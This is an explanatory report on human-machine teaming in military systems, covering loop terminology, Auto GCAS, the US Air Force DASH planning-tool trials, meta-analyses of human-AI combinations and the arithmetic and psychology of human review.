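# Human-machine teaming in military systems: error, labour, speed and accountability

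## What is human-machine teaming, and what is claimed for it?

In human-machine teaming, people and machines each do part of a task and can respond to each other. Armed forces apply the term to many arrangements. A fighter pilot may direct several uncrewed aircraft that fly themselves, an analyst may check objects that image-recognition software has marked in drone video, and a staff officer may choose among plans that a program has drafted. Advocates, most of them in defence ministries and the research institutes close to them, expect such teams to make fewer mistakes than people or machines alone, need fewer staff, and keep a person answerable for the use of force.

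The idea of human-machine teaming is decades older than the AI systems that now dominate the subject. People use the term loosely, so it needs clarifying before anyone can test the claims made for it.

### Tools, teams and full autonomy

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) say that human-machine teaming requires a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the person and the machine. Their policy guide, *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, was published by the Royal United Services Institute in London and the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington. Their example is a drone that operators send into contested airspace. The operators' rules of engagement limit what the drone may do, and the drone's classifications of possible targets during the flight change what the operators do next. They contrast this with artillery. A howitzer is a tool that the crew aims and fires. The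 crew can predict within known margins where the shell will land, and the gun produces no information of its own for them to take into account.

Full autonomy removes that exchange, because people play no part after designing the machine and switching it on. The closest example in common use is the loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Operators usually approve the strike, but *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. Whether such an attack is fully autonomous depends on whether the operator had already picked the target.

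### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for a person's share of control is the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take the next step, such as firing, until a person approves it. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a fast-firing gun under radar and computer control, works this way. It could destroy incoming rounds without human help, but Sparrow and Henschke (2023) explain in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

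When the human is on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Bode notes that the person may have only a limited time to do so. When the human is out of the loop (Bode writes "off"), the machine finds, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight.

Heller (2023) gives the standard definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Read literally, this includes weapons with a supervisor on the loop, since they can fire without the supervisor doing anything. Bode uses the term only for weapons with nobody in or on the loop. Two writers who agree on how every weapon works can therefore still disagree about how many autonomous weapons exist.

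Decision-support systems, a separate category, are software that gathers information or recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Bode distinguishes descriptive uses (collecting and organising data from many sensors), predictive uses (finding patterns and estimating what will happen) and prescriptive uses (advising on a course of action). The best-known example is Project Maven, a US programme that began in 2017 with software to detect and tag objects in surveillance footage. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds, is now the US military's main targeting and intelligence software.

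Much of this technology serves the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result of a strike. For targets that appear at short notice, American officers use a six-step version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Someone notices a possible target, establishes what and where it is, and keeps it under observation. In the "target" step, staff check that they may lawfully strike it, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain a commander's approval. Forces then carry out the strike and assess what it hit.

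The loop vocabulary was developed to describe the moment of firing, but software is now used well before it. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) say that machines can support jobs such as identifying targets, ranking them and recommending the weapon. A person who approves a strike is still in the loop, strictly speaking, but may be approving a target that software found, classified and ranked. Bode argues that attention to the final approval distracts from the earlier stages, including data preparation.

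### From the Fitts list to the centaur

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors, planning research on American air traffic control, tried to decide in general terms which tasks people should do and which machines should do. They wrote eleven short statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Fitts and his co-authors judged that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at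 once.

Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious about this than later readers. They said that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and Project Maven has since given software a job they gave to people, pattern perception. They also warned engineers 75 years ago not to assume that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. Anyone who proposes a human supervisor as the safeguard against machine error has to address that warning.

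The list drew much criticism. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that it wrongly assumes fixed strengths and weaknesses, and that giving a task to a computer creates new weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than simply cancelling a human one. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough approximation that captures the main pattern, that designers automate what machines do better. Both positions seem tenable, because the defence concerns which tasks designers hand over, while the criticism concerns what happens to the people afterwards. Bode finds the same logic in a 2018 British concept note on teaming, which divides tasks by what humans and machines are each "best at".

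A list of this kind allows only two answers per task. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) replaced these with a scale of ten levels. The wording that became standard is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
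| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

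Decision-support systems fall at levels 2 to 4. Level 5 has a human in the loop, and level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a refinement in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out), each of which can have a different level of automation. A targeting staff might let software collect and analyse images almost entirely on its own and suggest a target, but keep the strike under human control, so no single level of autonomy describes the whole system.

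The military version of the argument developed in Washington between about 2014 and 2016, among a fairly small group of people. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, wanted a "third offset", a way to make up for the growing strength of China and Russia as earlier American strategies had made up for Soviet numbers. He told a London audience in September 2015 that it would rest on human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, according to Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015). DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) shows that he was still describing it that way in May 2016. Before joining the Pentagon, Work had founded a programme on future warfare at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who now directed the programme, supplied much of the reasoning.

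The central argument of Scharre's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) is that machine intelligence is "brittle", meaning that it can beat people at a narrow task but fail badly outside the conditions its designers planned for. People cope with ambiguity and change, so the best system combines the two. His model was "centaur" chess, in which a human player consults a chess program and makes the final choice of move. Work liked to tell the story of a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) reported Work's second reason for combining people and machines, which was that algorithms learn from old data while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy.

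In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) concluded with little hedging that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat too. That is a big step from chess, which has fixed rules, lets both players see the whole board, and doesn't require them to tell combatants from civilians. The comparison also depends on how good the machines are at the time, and Scharre himself expected the division of tasks to keep shifting as they improved.

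Sparrow and Henschke accept that people and machines will fight together but doubt that the people will be in charge. They argue that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already set priorities and pick routes, while robots struggle with mud, stairs and loading ammunition. Machines may therefore take over the planning and leave the physical work to people, as already happens in Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms tell workers what to fetch. Sparrow and Henschke call a team directed by a machine a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. They expect there to be an ethical case for such teams if machine direction prevents friendly fire and keeps more soldiers alive.

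### Is a machine a teammate?

Several researchers doubt that "team" is the right word for these systems. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, see a "deep definitional crisis" in the field. They note that the British Ministry of Defence describes teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. That description covers a soldier who flies a drone with image-recognition software and passes what it finds to an artillery unit. Rickli and colleagues set a much stricter standard, which requires two-way communication, roles that shift as the task unfolds, and a shared understanding of the situation and of each other. By that standard, they placed Project Maven between a tool and a collaborator. They judged the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter,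 to be closer to a team but still not one.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) had already reached a similar verdict, describing a US military that wanted machines as partners but owned machines that were still largely tools. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley reports one proposed test, under which a teammate pursues the same goals as the people and coordinates its actions with them, while a tool needs direct instruction and completes only its assigned functions. Her own example of teaming in service, a landing aid for US Navy pilots called MAGIC CARPET, shows how hard the distinction is to apply. Landing on a carrier normally takes hundreds of small corrections. With the aid, the computer makes nearly all of them while the pilot maintains the flight path. The pilot and the computer do divide the work,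 but by the test she cites, the aid looks like a very good tool.

Nurkin and Siegel, by contrast, want the definition to be broad enough to include software with no physical form. Their definition is more useful for judging whether these arrangements work, since a strict one would exclude most of what armed forces use. The drawback is that "team" suggests a partner that understands the goal and bears some of the responsibility, and an object detector does neither.

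### The claim in parts

Advocates of human-machine teaming tend to present at least four claims about its benefits together. Each claim looks different depending on whether the team is compared with people working unaided or with a machine working alone.

Human-machine teaming is said to reduce errors in two ways. When Work spoke of machines that help people "make better decisions faster", he meant that the machine corrects the person, by noticing what a tired analyst misses or reminding a planner of a constraint. This can be tested by giving the same task to people with and without the software. Scharre's point about brittleness requires the person to correct the machine, so the test is to compare the team with the machine alone. The result depends on how many of the machine's errors the person catches and how many of its correct outputs the person wrongly overrules. The two claims need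 separate tests because a team can comfortably beat unaided people and still do worse than the software alone. Kaushal and colleagues make the strongest claim, that well-designed teams can outperform both. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, threatens the part of that claim that depends on the person correcting the machine.

Human-machine teaming is also claimed to save labour. Kaushal and colleagues expect staffs to shrink as software takes over staff functions, and Bode reports that Japan and Britain, which struggle to recruit, see AI as a possible answer to the shortage. But the supporting figures and statements often concern something other than how many people a force needs. Konaev and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that a convoy in which driverless trucks follow a crewed lead vehicle would put 37 percent fewer soldiers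 at risk, but the army may still need those soldiers for loading, repair or guard duty. Nurkin and Siegel speak of freeing people for higher-value tasks, which moves labour around without necessarily reducing it. Kaushal and colleagues also warn against assuming that fewer operators means a smaller force, since the machines need maintenance and support.

Proponents claim that teaming preserves accountability that full autonomy would lose. Accountability here means the duty of identifiable people or states to explain a decision and bear its consequences. As Konaev and colleagues note, the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI already make humans responsible for the development, use and outcomes of these systems. That rule applies equally to an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, so proponents of teaming must also promise that a person saw the evidence, understood it and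 could have refused. Bode warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental", there to reassure but with little effect on the decision.

The choice of comparison matters most for speed. A team with good software should be quicker than a staff working with maps and telephones, and its advocates count this as a benefit, but it is slower than a machine that needs no permission by however long the person takes to give it. Robert Work conceded that this is too long for some jobs, naming cyber attacks, electronic warfare and missiles arriving at Mach 6. In such cases nobody is there to correct the machine as it acts, and responsibility has to rest with whoever decided beforehand to switch it on.

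## Do teams of people and machines make fewer mistakes?

Machines can correct some human mistakes. The best military example is software that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, which the US Air Force credits with saving 12 pilots. It is much less clear that a person and a planning tool make fewer mistakes together than the better of them would alone. The Air Force has run trials that appear to test this, but its published error rates are for people and software working separately. Researchers outside the armed forces have measured combinations directly and found that, on average, they did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone.

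### A machine that corrects the pilot

Pilots who black out or are concentrating on something else sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is meant to prevent this. NASA, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory worked on it for nearly three decades. During testing it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the headquarters in charge of American fighter units.

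Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the software works. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile generated from elevation data on board. It does nothing until the two touch. The autopilot then immediately takes control, rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the ground is no longer a danger. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but, according to Defence Blog, can override the system. The pilot is therefore on the loop, or out of it if unconscious.

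A trainee from an allied air force, call sign Ocho, passed out during air combat practice over Arizona in May 2016. His instructor called "recover" over the radio several times. By the time Ocho came round and pulled on the stick, the aircraft's software had already begun the recovery. In two similar cases over Nevada in 2020, the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science. There would have been no time to get anyone's approval. Fighter Sweep, describing a student pilot's rescue, reported that a fighter takes about 15 seconds to fall from 17,000 feet to the ground, and a blackout can last far longer.

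The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory, which included a rescue in July 2020, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. If so, the system could prevent nearly three in four F-16 deaths, but this is a developer's estimate of what it can do, not a count of actual saves.

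Even counting the saves requires some judgment about what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes a disagreement over three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with all three saves, while Lockheed Martin, which has a commercial interest in claiming more, is sure of only one. Still, the basic finding seems solid, and air forces are acting on it. The F-35 has had the system since 2019. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel ordered it for its F-16s in December 2026, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

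However, Auto GCAS works in unusually favourable conditions. Geometry determines whether a flight path meets the ground, the ground is always a hazard and never disguised, and almost no pilot wants to hit it. An air-defence crew has no such simple test for whether a radar contact is an airliner, which the crew of the USS Vincennes had to decide in 1988. Auto GCAS also prevents deaths because it acts without the pilot's permission. It is therefore good evidence for letting a machine correct a person in a narrow emergency, but it doesn't show that a person's approval improves a machine's decisions.

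### Planning tools in the DASH trials

Planning an attack is a much less well-defined problem. In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week events, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Companies and the Air Force's own programmers built software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match them to targets. Each sprint covered one small part of the job. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* explains that the Air Force has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out where automation fits.

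DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, tested tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one military team built the tools. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was on a par with human performance.

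Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, was more guarded when he spoke to reporters that September. The software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff had produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. To catch that mistake, the person checking the plan has to know how the sensor works and what the weather is, and think to connect the two.

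If the tools' accuracy is "on a par" with people's, a thirtyfold rise in output also means a thirtyfold rise in faulty plans. The tools produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem, far more than a crew could check in an hour. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that the tools ranked their suggestions and usually gave reasons for the ranking. A crew could therefore look at just the top few, but the Air Force has given no figure for how often those are sound.

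Claude blamed the errors on the developers having only two weeks, and he expected later versions to do better. This has some support from the Department of War, which said that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

DASH 3, in September 2025, seemed to support his view. This time the task was to draft courses of action, or sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. American, Canadian and British personnel took around 19 minutes to produce their options, and evaluators judged 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. The best software tool scored 97 percent, according to the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The tools could generate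 plans in under a minute.

The planners who got about half their plans wrong were working under unusual conditions, so the result doesn't show how often military planners make mistakes in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, described some of these conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, allowed them an hour and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, the sea and the electromagnetic spectrum. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial also used unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data that participants use every day. Everyone received about 20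 pages of briefing documents, and the software retained them while the people forgot parts.

The 97 percent result also took human work. The company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This is reasonable before a trial, but in a war somebody would have to keep doing it as new information came in, and the result might suffer if they fell behind.

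The comparison was also uneven, because Ohlund compared the score of the best of six companies' tools with the overall figure for the people. The best of six human crews would presumably have beaten the human average too. Without scores for the other tools, nobody outside the programme can tell whether AI planners in general did better than people or only one well-prepared program did.

Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not include it properly, so staff told the crews about its effects, such as an airfield closing. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. The 97 percent figure is therefore little guide to whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described, a weapon that is wrong for the conditions. Ohlund did say that his team saw no hallucinations, the invented outputs for which language models are known. But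 the error with the infrared weapon in cloudy weather was different, because the software had left out a relevant fact.

Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps that lead to an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software did all 13, was right 97 percent of the time at each, and made independent errors that nobody caught, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of mistakes (0.97 to the 13th power). This is not a forecast, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and people would catch some of them, but it shows that a small error rate at each step can produce many flawed plans. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

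### Did any trial measure the team?

All these comparisons are between people and software. None of them shows how many mistakes remain when a person uses the software, and the argument for teaming depends on that.

DASH 1, in April 2025, came closest to answering this question. It examined decisions about which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software, which is roughly the right design. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that the team's average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions. But the error figure, "on par with human error", was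 for the machine's answers, not the team's decisions. Part of the gain in speed may also have come from practice, because the crews did the unaided run first.

DASH 2 apparently also made the right comparison. The Department of War said that the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using machines, and measured speed, quantity and quality. But the results it published were the speed, output and accuracy of the software. For DASH 3 there is only an impression from a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She may well have improved them, but the trial's published figures don't include the quality of the plans after people had worked on them.

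In May 2026 the Air Force ran a more ambitious trial that chained three tools together. The first identified what was on the battlefield, the second matched forces to it, and the third drafted courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said analysis was continuing and early trends pointed to faster decisions. He gave no accuracy figures, which matter more here than in the single-step trials because a mistake by the first tool becomes an input to the second.

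Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software that assessed runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened. The Air Force may therefore have the data to tell whether crews make fewer mistakes with the tools, but it has not published error rates. Errors may become harder to count, because Ohlund wants future scenarios to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

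The person's job is also changing. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that he expects people to go from helping create the options to receiving finished recommendations, already sorted and ranked, and making the final decisions. He calls this having a human "on the loop". By the usual definition the person is still in the loop, but their work becomes mostly checking.

A little arithmetic shows how hard it is for a checker to improve on good software. Let *a* be the share of the software's outputs that are right, *c* the share of its errors that the person catches and repairs, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrules. Then

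team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the team beats the software only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. Take a tool that is right 70 percent of the time. Out of 100 plans, 30 are faulty, and a person who repairs 20 of those can spoil up to 20 of the 70 good ones before the team falls behind. With a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, only three plans are faulty. If the person repairs two of them, spoiling just two of the 97 good plans cancels the gain.

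People whose own plans were valid 48 percent of the time might struggle to be that selective. But spotting a flaw in a finished plan may be much easier than writing a plan under time pressure, and the trials so far don't settle the question.

### Experiments that measured the combination

Civilian research has gone further, because many experiments have recorded how people do alone, how the AI does alone and how they do together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected these experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They found 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept the 74 that reported all three results in enough detail. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online, and most of the tasks asked them to choose among a fixed set of answers.

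To combine results from such different tasks, Vaccaro and her co-authors used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation higher. They used two baselines. They compared the combination with people alone to test whether AI helps people, and with the better of the person and the AI to test for what they call synergy, where the combination outperforms both.

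| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better member, in tasks of choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better member, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Against the better member, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
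| Against the better member, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI improved people's performance by a fair amount, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone than the combination did. Results varied greatly around these averages, depending most on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. Combinations beat both members when people were stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

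One set of experiments in the collection shows the pattern clearly because it changed only the task, keeping the interface and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent, so people's changes to the AI's answers introduced more errors than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

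That fits the advice of Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued for keeping uses of AI narrow enough that officers have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. But officers need the least help with these jobs. DASH 3 was closer to the hotel reviews, because its tool far outscored the people. If the pattern carries over, a crew using that tool would have produced much better plans than a crew without it, but slightly worse plans than the tool alone.

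The finding may not carry over neatly to military systems. Drafting a course of action is more like creating content than picking an answer from a list, and the average effect in creative tasks was positive, though too uncertain to rule out zero. Approving or rejecting a proposed target, by contrast, is a decision between options. In more than 95 percent of the combinations that Vaccaro and her co-authors studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how military decision-support systems are supposed to work.

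The averages also give every mistake the same weight. A person who wrongly rejects ten sound plans but stops one strike on a hospital lowers the team's accuracy, yet has done something very valuable. Vaccaro and her co-authors similarly argue that in medicine and bail decisions, keeping a person involved can be worthwhile if it prevents rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. This is a strong argument for human review in targeting, but only if people catch those errors, and average accuracy can't show whether they do.

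### Has better AI changed the result?

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and her co-authors counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023, so a reader could reasonably have expected newer systems to produce an overall gain.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the first analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in the first analysis, combinations beat people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53, but fell short of the better member, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 comparisons in which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work,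 but the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different evidence. Both had to work around the fact that experimenters often don't test people alone, AI alone and the two together, and military trials have the same gap.

The 2026 analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 data had assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer result is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. It does fit Auto GCAS, though, where the pilot flies, the software watches for the ground, and neither spends time checking the other's work. In much military decision support, the software makes a complete recommendation and the person then has to make the same decision again.

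Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the pessimistic average is due more to how the experiments were designed than to the people in them. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the studies included conditions with feedback. When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning, human-AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two working alone (*g* of 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48), but when they got explanations without feedback, combinations clearly did worse (−0.31). Explanations may help only people who have had a chance to learn when to trust the AI.

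No study in the set varied feedback deliberately, so Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do. If they are right about feedback, training could help a good deal, because a crew in a simulator can learn at once whether its plan would have worked. In war, a damage assessment may come late or be wrong, and an officer who rejects a proposed target may never find out whether it was a real one.

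Some recent experiments have found human-machine teams that outperformed both the people and the machine working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model, which had received the output of a conventional optimisation algorithm. They scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with only the algorithm. A well-designed team can therefore do better than the overall average.

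Medicine offers an even clearer case. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made systematically different errors that tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues note that gains like this are well documented when researchers combine independent judgments statistically. A targeting officer's judgment is rarely independent, because the officer usually sees the software's answer first. An officer who leans towards that answer will tend to repeat its mistakes.

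## When does a human check remove errors, and when does it add them?

A human check removes errors when the machine is wrong fairly often and the person can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones. It adds errors when the machine is nearly always right and the person overrules it even slightly too often. American air-defence crews have wrongly trusted their systems and wrongly contradicted them. In 2003, Patriot missile crews accepted false classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes reported that an aircraft was diving towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing, and they shot down an airliner. Experiments suggest that future army officers follow bad advice less often than civilians do, but they don't show that military education is the reason.

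### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *m* of cases. A person reviews every output, catches a share *d* of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct outputs. What remains is the errors the person missed plus the correct outputs the person spoiled:

final error rate = *m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

and the check helps only if *md* is greater than (1 − *m*)*f*.

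In a hypothetical system, the machine errs 5 percent of the time and a person catches 40 percent of its errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and the person catches 20 and misses 30. If the person also overrules 1 percent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 9.5 errors, and the final error rate is 3.95 percent. If the person catches the same 20 errors but overrules 3 percent of the correct outputs, that adds 28.5 errors, and the final rate is 5.85 percent, higher than the 5 percent rate with no check.

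Equivalently, *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *m*)/*m*, the odds that the machine is right. If the machine errs 5 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. If it errs 30 percent of the time, the figure is only 2.3. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious therefore does little good by itself, because rejecting more outputs of every kind raises both *d* and *f*.

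| Machine's error rate | Most correct outputs the person can overrule before the check does harm, if they catch 40% of errors | The same limit if they catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that *d* and *f* stay the same from case to case, and that a person who rejects a wrong output always replaces it with a right one. The last assumption is optimistic, because a planner who correctly rejects a bad plan may write another bad one. If only half the repairs in the example succeed, the person removes 10 errors per 1,000 instead of 20, and overruling 1 percent of the correct outputs adds almost as many back.

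The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, but in war they are not. If missing a machine error is *K* times as harmful as overruling a correct output, the check is worth having when *Kmd* is greater than (1 − *m*)*f*. In the example where the person overrules 3 percent of correct outputs, *K* only needs to be a little over 1.4. A review of proposed targets easily passes that test if a missed error means bombing civilians and a wrong rejection means only a delay. Air defence is a harder case, because a crew that wrongly holds its fire may lose the people it is protecting.

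### Why people miss a machine's errors

There are several reasons to expect *d* to be low. The best known is automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. The bias can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the accounting software was faulty.

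People are also bad at watching for rare events. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask people to monitor the machine, which they do even less reliably. Even a motivated person can't keep proper watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A reviewer whose machine errs 5 percent of the time sees a faulty output about once in 20 cases. If the machine errs 0.1 percent of the time, the reviewer is right to agree with it in about 999 cases out of 1,000.

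Knowing a system well does little to keep people from relying on it too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried its Autopilot in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had missed his exits because he was busy with messages and calls. Within weeks, another driver died while using Autopilot. Investigators found that he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

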